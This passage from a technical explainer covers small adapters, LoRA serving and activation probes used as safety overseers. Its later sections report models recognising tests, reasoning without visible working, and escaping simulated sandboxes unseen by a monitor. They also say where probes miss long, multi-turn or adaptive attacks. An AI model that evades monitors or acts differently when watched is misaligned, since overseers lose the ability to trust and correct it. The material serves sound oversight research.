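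The result for soft prompts mostly reflects the training settings. Every method used a learning rate of 0.00005, whereas Lester and colleagues used 0.3 for prompt tuning on T5, 6,000 times higher. On two of the largest datasets, prompt tuning scored 59.9 and 0.7, compared with 59.2 and 0.5 for the untrained model, so training the prompts had apparently made almost no difference. P-Tuning scored 89.4 on one paraphrase dataset and zero on three other datasets. Belanec and colleagues say that soft prompts would probably need separate tuning for each dataset. The benchmark therefore shows that soft prompts are a bad choice for someone who won't tune the training settings, but it doesn't measure how well they can perform with better settings.

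The (IA)³ result may also be too low, because the experiment seems to have used a weaker version of the method. Liu and colleagues' design would have 524,288 parameters on this model, but the reported count is 196,608. That equals 32 × (1,024 + 1,024 + 4,096), which suggests that the third vector scaled the feed-forward block's output instead of its inner activations.

All the methods did worse than the original model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model scored 79.2%, LoRA 69.1%, and (IA)³, LNTuning and BitFit 68.3%. LoRA improved the score on only one of the three code datasets. A likely reason is that training on short reference solutions taught the model to stop writing out its own, more careful reasoning. Belanec and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may suit such tasks better.

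Many of the large gains probably come from learning the answer format. On a paraphrase dataset of paired questions, the untrained model scored 0.5 and LoRA scored 88.2. The untrained model could already recognise paraphrases, since it scored 78.8 on another paraphrase dataset, so a better prompt might have produced much of the gain. The benchmark uses one fixed instruction per dataset for the untrained model, so it doesn't measure how often training beats a good prompt.

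Belanec and colleagues also trained each method with five random seeds on seven of the datasets. LoRA averaged 84.6 on a small inference dataset, with a standard deviation of 13.0, and 24.2 on a pronoun dataset, with a standard deviation of 25.8. LNTuning's standard deviations were 0.8 or less, but it averaged 47.2 on the inference dataset, where the untrained model scored 47.0. On HellaSwag it averaged 64.0, compared with 62.2 without training and 92.1 in the main experiment. Those runs seem to have been stable because they hardly changed the model, so a small spread between seeds is reassuring only when the score has also improved.

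### Criteria other than the score

Ostermann and colleagues compare prompting, training and steering on eight criteria, based on published results. A plus means the literature commonly demonstrates the property, a minus means it reports a limitation, and a zero means the evidence is mixed or thin.

| Criterion | Prompt | Full fine-tuning | Soft prompt | LoRA | Computed steering vector | Trained activation edit |
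|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: stable results on similar inputs | 0 | + | + | + | + | + |
| Generalisation to new settings | 0 | + | + | + | 0 | + |
| Specificity: little effect on other behaviour | 0 | − | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| Low computing cost | + | − | + | + | + | 0 |
| Little data needed | + | − | 0 | 0 | + | 0 |
| Composability: combines with other adaptations | + | − | + | + | 0 | 0 |
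| Usability | + | − | − | − | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + | + | + |

The criteria are a useful checklist, but several of the ratings are too generous. Soft prompts get a plus for reliability based on one paper, by Lester and colleagues, although *PEFT-Bench* shows that soft prompt training fails easily. The plus for generalisation comes from Lester and colleagues' transfer tests, where a single set of textbook questions accounted for most of the advantage.

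Computed steering vectors get a plus for reliability, but Tan and colleagues found that vectors often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs. The specificity rating is based on MMLU scores falling by only 2% to 4%. Bao and colleagues' arithmetic tests showed that written reasoning can deteriorate much more than multiple-choice scores like these indicate. Nearly all the evidence on trained activation edits comes from the paper that introduced one such method, LoReFT.

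Ostermann and colleagues give LoRA a plus for composability, although they write in the main text that combining several LoRA modules cleanly "remains challenging". They describe their ratings as indicative rather than definitive.

Reversibility is the best-supported criterion because it follows from how the methods work. Removing a separate module leaves exactly the original model. Small modules therefore suit changes that are temporary or apply only to some requests, and they make before-and-after tests easy to run.

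### Serving many modules from one model

A server can run many LoRA modules at once if it doesn't merge them. For an input x, an adapted matrix gives

W′x = Wx + (α / r) B(Ax)

The first term uses the same matrix W for every request, so the server can compute it for the whole batch in one operation. Only the second term differs between tasks. In the example model, rank-8 modules on all matrices add 21 million multiplications per token, about 0.3% of the total.

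The second term is small but awkward to compute. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that different users' adapters can't go into the same batched multiplication as the shared weights. The adapters may also have different ranks and sit in different parts of memory.

Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, built a system around this separation. It works roughly as follows:

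1. Keep all the adapters in the computer's main memory, which is much larger than the GPU's.
2. Copy the adapters needed for the current batch to the GPU.
3. Compute the shared term for all requests together, and use special GPU routines for the adapters, so that low-rank ones don't need padding to match the others.
4. Meanwhile, check the queue to predict which adapters the next batch needs, and load them early.

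GPU memory also has to hold the keys and values of every text in progress. At two bytes per number, a rank-8 module on all of the example model's matrices takes 42 MB, as much as the keys and values of 320 tokens. S-LoRA stores adapters, keys and values in one pool of equal-sized pages, so space left by a finished text can hold an adapter. It could serve thousands of adapters from a single GPU. Its throughput was up to 4 times that of vLLM, a popular serving program whose LoRA support was basic at the time, and up to 30 times that of Hugging Face's library.

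One such system, a web application described in *LoRA Land* (2024), served 25 adapted versions of Mistral 7B to thousands of people from one A100 GPU.

vLLM later adopted a similar design, and S-LoRA's advantage shrank. *LoRazor* (2026) compares systems with 128 adapters in use. A version of S-LoRA ported for the test ran at 0.77 times vLLM's throughput on a Llama model and 1.34 times on a Mistral model. LoRazor itself reached 2.55 and 3.02 times. vLLM still slows down as requests use more different adapters, and LoRazor avoids part of this cost by switching adapters off for some of the computation. That can change the answers, so a developer should test the adapted model with this setting turned on.

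Another way to save memory is to compress the adapters together. Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Compress then Serve*, approximate each adapter i as

BᵢAᵢ ≈ UΣᵢVᵀ

All the adapters share U and V, which stay on the GPU, so the server loads only the small matrix Σᵢ for each task. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 numbers, while Σᵢ has 4,096 if the shared basis has rank 64. With over 1,000 adapters, sharing U and V raised throughput by a factor of 1.6, to 80% of the throughput with a single adapter.

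The compression loses information, especially when the tasks have little in common, so Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues group similar adapters and give each group its own basis. The adapters still worked when the reconstruction error was around 60%, which suggests that much of what a trained adapter contains is unnecessary for its task.

Large services must also assign adapters to machines. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) bases the assignment on each adapter's rank and popularity. Within the same limits on response time, its system handled up to twice as many requests as S-LoRA, or the same workload with half as many GPUs.

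Switching LoRA modules partway through a long conversation can also cause a delay. An ordinary module can change the keys and values of the whole text, so the server has to process the conversation again. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) studies modules that take effect only from the point where they are called, so the server can reuse the keys and values stored for the earlier text. This would suit an assistant that briefly needs a specialised module, for example to check an answer.

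### Merging and combining modules

Merging removes even the small overhead of the second term but limits the server to one task at a time. Sheng and colleagues found that with many tasks, the gain from sharing a batch far exceeds the overhead of keeping the modules separate.

Merging several modules into the same weights is riskier, because every module then acts on every request. For example, two rank-1 modules, b₁a₁ᵀ and b₂a₂ᵀ, might have a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). For an input x = (2, 0) from the first task, the first module adds (a₁·x)b₁ = 2b₁, as intended. The second adds (a₂·x)b₂ = 1.2b₂, even though x is unrelated to its task. It would add nothing only if a₂ were at right angles to x. Later layers then receive inputs that did not occur when either module was trained.

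Steering vectors interfere in the same way when their directions overlap. Ostermann and colleagues also warn that steering might conflict with or bypass behaviour the model learned in safety training, and that researchers don't yet understand these interactions well.

It is therefore safer to load one module per request. If a request needs two, such as one for a company's tone and one for medical coding, the developer can instead train a single module on examples that show both. If the developer loads the two together, the combination needs its own test, because modules that score well separately may not work well together.

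### When the base model changes

A module works only with the model it was made for. A LoRA module is a correction to particular weight matrices, and a soft prompt or steering vector relies on particular activations. If the model's developer releases a new version, the module may no longer have the intended effect, even if all the dimensions are the same. The training data and tests can be reused, but the module usually needs retraining.

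*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) introduced a framework that let app developers train LoRA adapters for Apple's on-device model. Each adapter specialised the shared model for one use and took about 160 MB, so an app with four adapted features would need about 640 MB on every device. Apple told developers to train a separate adapter for each version of the model, host the adapters on a server and let each device download the one that matches its version.

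Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* page now lists three model versions: one for operating systems 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. When a developer asked for an updated toolkit in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, the reply was that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27, with no reason given. Apps that relied on custom adapters have to return to prompts or use a different model, which the framework now allows.

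Apple still uses adapters in its own products. Apple says its latest image model runs on its servers with adapters for certain editing features, such as Spatial Reframing in Photos. Apple controls both the model and these adapters, so it can update them together.

Prompts depend on the model version too. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* tells developers to test their prompts with each new model and, if necessary, keep a separate prompt for each version. But rewriting a prompt takes much less work than retraining an adapter. Before building a product on small modules, a developer should find out how long the base model will stay available and who decides when it changes. With openly released weights, the developer can keep the old version indefinitely.

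### An acceptance test

In this invented example, a housing association wants to sort tenants' repair requests into 12 categories, such as plumbing, heating and damp. It has an 8-billion-parameter model and 1,600 requests that staff have labelled.

1. Split the messages by date: the oldest 1,000 for training, the next 200 for validation and the latest 400 for the final test. Keep all messages from the same tenant in one group, since two messages about the same leak would make the test too easy.
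2. Write the best prompt you can, using the 200 validation messages to compare versions. Spend about as much effort on this as on tuning the adapter.
3. Set the limits for passing before looking at any test results.
4. Train a rank-8 LoRA module with five random seeds and choose one by its validation score.
5. Run the tests on the software that will serve the model, with the same compression and other settings.

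| Test | Limit | Without the adapter | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 latest messages, correct | At least 3 points above the best prompt | 84.0% | 89.5% |
| The other four seeds, same messages | At most one below the best prompt | 84.0% | 90.0%, 89.0%, 88.5%, 82.0% |
| 200 messages from a newly acquired estate, correct | At most 2 points below the best prompt | 79.0% | 78.0% |
| 300 mathematics problems with written solutions, correct | A fall of at most 3 points | 78.0% | 76.7% |
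| 200 harmful requests, refused | A fall of at most 3 points | 96.0% | 85.0% |
| 200 harmless requests that sound alarming, refused | A rise of at most 2 points | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The first three rows compare the adapter with the best sorting prompt. The other rows compare the model with and without the adapter on identical inputs, to show what the adapter changed.

On the latest messages, the adapter was right and the prompt wrong 38 times, and the reverse happened 16 times. The difference is 22 messages, or 5.5 points. Its standard error is about √(38 + 16) / 400, or 1.8 points, so the true gain is probably between 1.9 and 9.1 points. The adapter is very likely better than the prompt, but the gain could be smaller than the 3 points the association asked for. Labelling more test messages would narrow the range.

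One of the five seeds scored below the prompt. The association can still use the module it chose, but it can't assume that the next training run will work, so every retrained module has to pass the same test.

On the new estate, the adapter passed but did no better than the prompt. The adapter may have learned how the existing tenants describe their problems, or the names of their buildings. An obvious next step is to add labelled messages from the new estate to the training data.

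The mathematics problems check for forgetting. The adapter's score is four answers lower, which could easily be chance.

The adapter fails only the refusal test. The original model refused 192 of the 200 harmful requests, and the adapted model refused 170. A sorting score therefore isn't enough to judge an adapter, and Apple also tells developers to evaluate theirs for safety. The harmless requests, such as how to kill black mould or get into a flat without a key, test whether the model refuses too much.

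The association can easily fix this by loading the adapter only for sorting and restricting its output to the 12 category names, so it can't write a harmful answer. This wouldn't work if the adapter also had to draft replies to tenants. The developers would then have to add examples of appropriate refusals to the training data, train again and repeat all the tests.

When a new version of the base model arrives, the association should first run the old prompt on it. If the prompt alone sorts 90% of the messages correctly, the association no longer needs the adapter.

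## Building cheap overseers from the model itself

An acceptance test covers only the inputs its writers thought of, so companies also run overseers, systems that check what a model reads, writes or does while it is in use and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. The overseer is often a second language model, which is expensive. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

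The alternative is to train a small module that turns the frozen model into its own overseer. This should add little compute, because the module uses activations the model has already computed. The overseer also shares the model's knowledge, so it might detect a dangerous chemistry question that a smaller model would miss. A more speculative advantage is that a module with few parameters may have too little capacity to learn the mistakes raters made when labelling its training data. This would matter most when the model has more knowledge than the raters.

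### The reporter problem

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the difficulty with a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage looks best. Some actions might swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera, so that the footage looks fine even though the diamond is gone. The predictor must represent this tampering somewhere in its activations, or it couldn't predict the footage correctly.

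The natural remedy is to attach a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it only on cases they understand. At least two kinds of reporter would do well on those cases:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and gives that as its answer.

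A human simulator and a direct translator give different answers only when the footage would fool people. If the raters mislabel 20 of 1,000 training clips, a perfect human simulator matches 100% of the labels and a perfect direct translator matches 98%, so training favours the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties that might reverse that balance, and found a counterexample to each. The last row of the table comes from a later proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

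| What training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The translator only has to locate a few concepts, while the simulator needs a whole model of human judgement | Translation gets longer as the predictor gets larger and stranger, but the simulator stays the same size |
| Computation | The translator looks up what the predictor has already worked out | Simulating a person may be cheap on the questions used in training |
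| Use of late steps in the predictor's computation | The simulator needs the predicted footage, which comes last | The predictor may settle what people will believe before it settles what is true |
| Working with many different predictors | A translation fits only one predictor | A simulator can check which predictor it is attached to and give nonsense for all others |
| Inconsistent answers across inputs | The simulator treats each input separately | A simulator can also learn to look consistent |
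| Answers that are easy to predict | The translator's answers depend on more of the predictor's state | A reporter can use that state as a random number to choose among stories that people would believe |

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so they rejected a proposal if they found one plausible counterexample. They didn't claim that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator. They were most hopeful about penalising computation, because well-chosen training questions might make simulating a human too slow.

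### Which errors a small module can learn

Using a small module is a strict form of the complexity penalty. How well it works depends on the kind of errors the raters make.

Suppose they label 100,000 clips and get 2% wrong at random. With N labels and an error rate of p, the number of bits needed to record which ones are wrong is about

N [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

which comes to roughly 14,000. A linear probe on one layer of the example model has 4,096 weights, or room for about 8,200 bits at the earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter. It can't memorise all of the errors. With only 1,000 clips, however, the errors take up about 140 bits, and 4,096 weights are generally enough to fit any set of labels. The protection against random errors therefore needs many more labels than parameters.

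Systematic errors are a bigger problem. If raters go wrong whenever the footage looks normal, a probe can reproduce all of their mistakes by learning a single rule, "does this look normal to a person?" This takes very few parameters if the frozen model already represents how things look to people. Language models probably do, because they learn from text that people wrote. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2021 that it may become unclear whether such a model's words express its own beliefs or predict what a person would say.

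The complexity penalty works only if the reporter has to contain its own model of human judgement. A low parameter count can stop a small module from learning a human simulator from scratch, but the module can still select one that the frozen model learned in pretraining, much as training 13 parameters was enough to bring out mathematical reasoning.

### Probes and retrained layers

The simplest overseer of this kind is a linear probe. With h as an activation, w as a trained vector and b as a trained constant, it computes

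probability of harm = σ(w·h + b)

A steering vector for a character trait can serve as w in the same way.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with biological weapons. They trained them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and tested them on other prompts, including about 2,500 from people who had tried to break an earlier safety system. They compared the probes with separate classifiers of four sizes, and with a copy of the model's final layer that they retrained to output "harmful" or "not". This copy runs as a separate branch, so it can't affect the model's normal answers.

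| Detector | Approximate cost, as a share of running the model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| The same probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Slightly better than a separate classifier costing 25% |

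The compute figures for the retrained layer and the first two probes are only illustrative, because the actual figures depend on confidential details of the model. But a single layer clearly needs far less compute than a separate model a quarter of the main model's size.

Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. The partly retrained models also did worse on held-out synthetic data than fully trained classifiers that matched them on the new attacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to the knowledge in the larger underlying model, which helps with unfamiliar inputs. The result is good evidence for the argument from shared knowledge, but the partly retrained models may also have had less capacity to learn quirks of the synthetic data, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

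#### A probe in production

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a working system for Anthropic's models, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their probe uses the activations of all layers. In the example model, it would have 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights and take about 262,000 operations per token, less than 0.002% of the model's own operations.

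The probe has to give a verdict while the model is still writing, but each training label covers a whole conversation. A harmful conversation often begins harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to raise its score from the first word. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to avoid this. They averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm, and they weighted the loss at each position t by

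wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions. If a harmful conversation has scores of −4, −2 and 3 at three points, the weights are 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992. The probe can therefore treat the harmless opening as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless conversation, the same formula puts most of the weight on the position that comes closest to a false alarm.

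About 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attempts to get harmful answers succeeded against the probe. It did almost as well as a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that used fewer layers did worse, and the full probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions.

The final system runs the probe on everything. When the score passes a threshold, it calls a separate classifier and combines the two raw scores:

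final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared this with three systems that had no probe. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts by testers | Real requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
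| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the third system, the small classifier uses a third as much computation as the larger one and runs on all traffic, while the larger one runs on about 10% of it. The total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the computation needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no computation and passes on 5.5% of traffic, for a total of 0.055, about an eighth as much. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1% of that needed to run the model, down from 23.7% for the company's first such system.

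The gain in robustness is less certain, because testers found only one vulnerability in the probe system in 198,000 attempts. If that system were only as robust as the third one, they would still find one or none about half of the time. At the first system's rate, the chance would be about 12%. These estimates treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger. Still, the results support the claim that the probe cut costs eightfold without an obvious loss of protection.

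A probe that uses this little compute would be a poor overseer on its own. It escalates 5.5% of traffic, while the combined system flags 0.05%, so the combined system flags only about 1 of every 110 conversations the probe escalates.

#### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind trained probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The probes used activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers tested them on kinds of input that the training data didn't cover. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones took 22 times the computing resources.

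| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
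| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight. The version in the last row averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Kramár and colleagues chose it for further tests. It uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to run a language model as the classifier.

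The linear probes have the fewest parameters in the table, and the one that averages over the whole prompt missed almost every long attack. Suppose harmful tokens score 5, other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose average is above zero. A prompt with ten harmful tokens and two others averages 4, so the probe flags it. With ten harmful tokens and 990 others, the average is −0.94, and the probe misses the attack. On short prompts, the rules "most of this is harmful" and "part of this is harmful" give nearly the same answers, so training on them did not favor the second rule, which was the intended one.

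Both linear probes have the same number of trained weights, and the moving average changes only how the probe combines the scores after training. That change alone reduced missed long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%, but raised false alarms on long harmless prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%. How a probe generalises therefore depends heavily on choices that the parameter count doesn't reflect. Kramár and colleagues found that choosing the design reduced error over 13 times as much as picking the best of 100 random seeds.

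The weighted error also understates the gap between the chosen probe and the language model, because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting makes sense when attacks are rare, but the probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten, compared with 21% for Flash.

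Combining the two again works well. When the probe decided the clear cases and Flash decided the 8% in between, the error was lower than for either alone, although the error bars are wide. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Shared blind spots

An overseer that relies on a model's knowledge may also have the model's gaps. If the model doesn't represent some danger, no probe on its activations can detect that danger. An input that misleads the model might also shift the activations the probe depends on, causing both to fail.

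The available evidence is mildly reassuring. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared how detectors ranked the same attacks and found that the probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also worked better than combining two separate classifiers. Internal activations evidently carry information that a model given only the text tends to miss.

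But those comparisons are between detectors, so they don't measure whether a probe tends to fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. The earlier Anthropic study comes closer to measuring this. Its detectors did well on 2,500 human-written attacks, each of which had drawn a harmful answer from a Claude 3.5 model. However, the probes ran on Claude 3 Sonnet, and the attackers hadn't been trying to get past a probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built from the model being attacked.

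A developer can measure how much the probe's failures overlap with the guarded model's by taking inputs on which the model behaved badly and comparing the probe's miss rate on them with a separate classifier's. Until such results exist, a mixed system like Anthropic's is sensible because the separate classifier covers at least some of the gaps, although it can only check what the probe passes on to it.

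### Adapters that answer questions about activations

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. LatentQA, a method from 2024, trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The model being trained can be a frozen copy of the other model with a trainable adapter, and this copy already processes activations of that kind.

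Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models of this type on a wider range of tasks:

- conversations about activations, from the original LatentQA data
- yes-or-no classification questions
- predicting the words that came before or after a given stretch of activations, which needs no labels

Even narrowly trained versions generalised well to new kinds of question, and each added type of data improved results further. In one demonstration, a model had learned to play the game Taboo, in which it had to get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle used the model's activations to identify both the game and the secret word.

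Such answers are hard to interpret because an oracle may recover the surrounding text from the activations and reason from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and warns that it can match the performance of a true oracle. In the Taboo example, a user who read the hints might also guess "tree". A useful control would be to give the hints to an ordinary language model and ask it for the secret word. The oracle's answers are evidence of access to hidden knowledge only to the extent that they are more accurate than that model's.

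Text inversion resembles the human simulator. In both, the reporter recovers what an outside observer could see and infers its answer from that, without using what the model has computed internally. The word-prediction task may encourage this, since it rewards an oracle for reconstructing text.

The same paper finds faults in both the conversational data and the word-prediction task. Its improved recipe uses better conversations, text written by the model under study, and activations from several layers and token positions, which are injected more strongly into the oracle. These changes only partly solve the problems. According to the paper, the largest further gains will probably come from a better task that needs no labels.

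For now, an oracle is more useful for suggesting what to investigate than for settling whether a model is hiding something. If it reports that a model is trying to steer users towards a particular product, a developer can test that directly.

### Adapters that describe what a model has learned

Another approach is to identify what fine-tuning changed in a model. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) treats this as question answering. The input is a weight change δ and a question, such as "What topic have you been trained to discuss?", and the output is an answer in ordinary language.

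A weight change can have millions of entries, far too many to write into a prompt. The method applies the change directly to an interpreter model, which is the original model M with a trained adapter A. Weight changes simply add, so their order doesn't matter:

(M + A) + δ = (M + δ) + A

The interpreter that has received the weight change, on the left side, is the same network as the fine-tuned model with an adapter that makes it describe itself, on the right. The design relies on the model already having some ability to use its own weight changes, so the adapter only has to connect that ability to the answers.

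*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains such an adapter on many models at once:

1. Fine-tune N copies of the model with LoRA, each to show a different known behaviour. One group of 28, for example, answers mathematics questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password.
2. At each training step, pick several of these models and several prompts for each.
3. Merge each model's own LoRA module into its weights and keep it frozen. Add the shared introspection adapter, and train only this adapter to state the behaviour.
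4. Keep some models out of this training. Let the adapter describe them, and have another language model rate each description from 1 to 10 for accuracy.
5. Build preference pairs that set the true description of a behaviour against descriptions of unrelated ones.

Keeping some models out of training makes it possible to test whether an adapter can describe new behaviours. Telling 100 known behaviours apart takes less than 7 bits of information per model, so an adapter could learn only to recognise each training model and output the matching description.

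This design improves on the diamond example because the researchers planted the behaviours themselves, so the labels don't depend on anyone's judgement of how a model appears to behave. Someone who read a few transcripts of the password model would conclude that it is bad at mathematics. An adapter that imitated this reader would get the wrong answer in training, so direct translation and human simulation no longer have the same loss.

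The advantage applies only to behaviours that researchers can think of and plant. A habit that emerges unintentionally during months of reinforcement learning may change the weights differently from training a LoRA module to produce one behaviour. The preference pairs are also fairly easy to judge, since a description of an unrelated behaviour is more obviously wrong than one with the right topic but the wrong password.

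Wang, Engels and colleagues found earlier that neither LoRA nor a steering vector enabled a model to report that it had a hidden trigger. An adapter trained specifically for such reports may do better, but adding it changes the network's weights, so the answer doesn't come from the same network that is in use. A developer should treat the answer as a lead and check it by testing the fine-tuned model without the adapter.

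### Steering as a test of behaviour under observation

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves better when it recognises them. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on findings from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

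Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't gives limited evidence when 96% of runs mention one. In a set of 500, only 20 don't, and those 20 may differ in other ways. A model can also represent something without writing it down.

Steering allows a more controlled comparison because it leaves the scenario unchanged. The tester computes a vector from contrasting examples, such as conversations that are clearly tests and similar ones from ordinary use. Subtracting this vector while the model runs should weaken the model's representation of being tested. The tester then measures how often the model misbehaves.

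The invented results below include two controls:

| Condition | Runs with misbehaviour, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No steering | 10 (2.0%) |
| Random vector of the same length | 12 (2.4%) |
| Vector for an unrelated concept | 25 (5.0%) |
| Test vector subtracted | 45 (9.0%) |

Subtracting the test vector raised misbehaviour by 7 points, but steering with a vector for an unrelated concept raised it by 3, probably because strong steering along any meaningful direction disturbs the model's usual caution. The remaining 4-point difference has a standard error of about 1.6, so it is unlikely to be chance. The tester could strengthen the evidence by trying several strengths and by adding the test vector, which should reduce misbehaviour.

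An increase like this suggests that the model's good behaviour partly depended on recognising the test. It doesn't mean that the model would misbehave in 9% of real cases, because a steered model is in an artificial state. Test scenarios also tend to involve temptations and suspicious details, so a vector made from them could include a general sense that something is wrong. Subtracting the vector would then make the model less careful for reasons unrelated to being watched. Making the vector from examples that differ only in whether they are tests reduces this problem.

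If the model's behaviour doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret. The model may behave equally well whether or not it recognises a test, or the vector may have missed the representation that matters. Cai and colleagues found several unrelated sets of vectors for one task. A model could similarly represent a test in several directions, and removing one might leave the others intact. Strong steering can also damage the model's reasoning, and that damage might prevent misbehaviour that takes skill.

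A negative result is more convincing if the tester has evidence that the vector worked, such as the steered model no longer mentioning tests and a separately trained probe no longer detecting them. Even then, the result applies only to the scenarios tested.

### Activations and visible reasoning

According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically monitor an AI agent with a second language model that reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes to plan them. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable. Better pretraining makes a model better at solving problems without writing out the steps, and reinforcement learning can give it more control over what it writes.

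AISI sees the same trend in its tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

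According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but warns that monitors relying only on actions or written reasoning may reliably catch less misbehaviour in future. This makes activation-based overseers more valuable, but they aren't ready to replace those monitors. Someone must decide in advance what a probe should detect, whereas written reasoning can reveal a plan that nobody anticipated. Activation oracles can be asked open questions, but it is hard to tell whether their answers come from the model's hidden knowledge or from reconstructed text.

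Monitoring actions alone isn't enough either. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. A probe on the model's activations might have caught some of the others, but that would need a separate test.

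## Changing a model's character with small modules, and unintended effects

Vectors and adapters can also change a model's character, meaning traits such as flattery, caution or honesty that show in all kinds of conversation. A developer may intend such a change, or it may be a side effect of training on something narrow, such as a set of new facts.

### From a trait description to a vector

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic automated the search for steering vectors that represent character traits. The developer supplies only a trait and a short description, such as "sycophancy: telling users what they want to hear". The rest runs roughly as follows:

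1. A language model writes pairs of opposite system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, along with questions likely to reveal it.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. A judge model scores every answer for the trait, and the pipeline drops answers that didn't follow their prompt.
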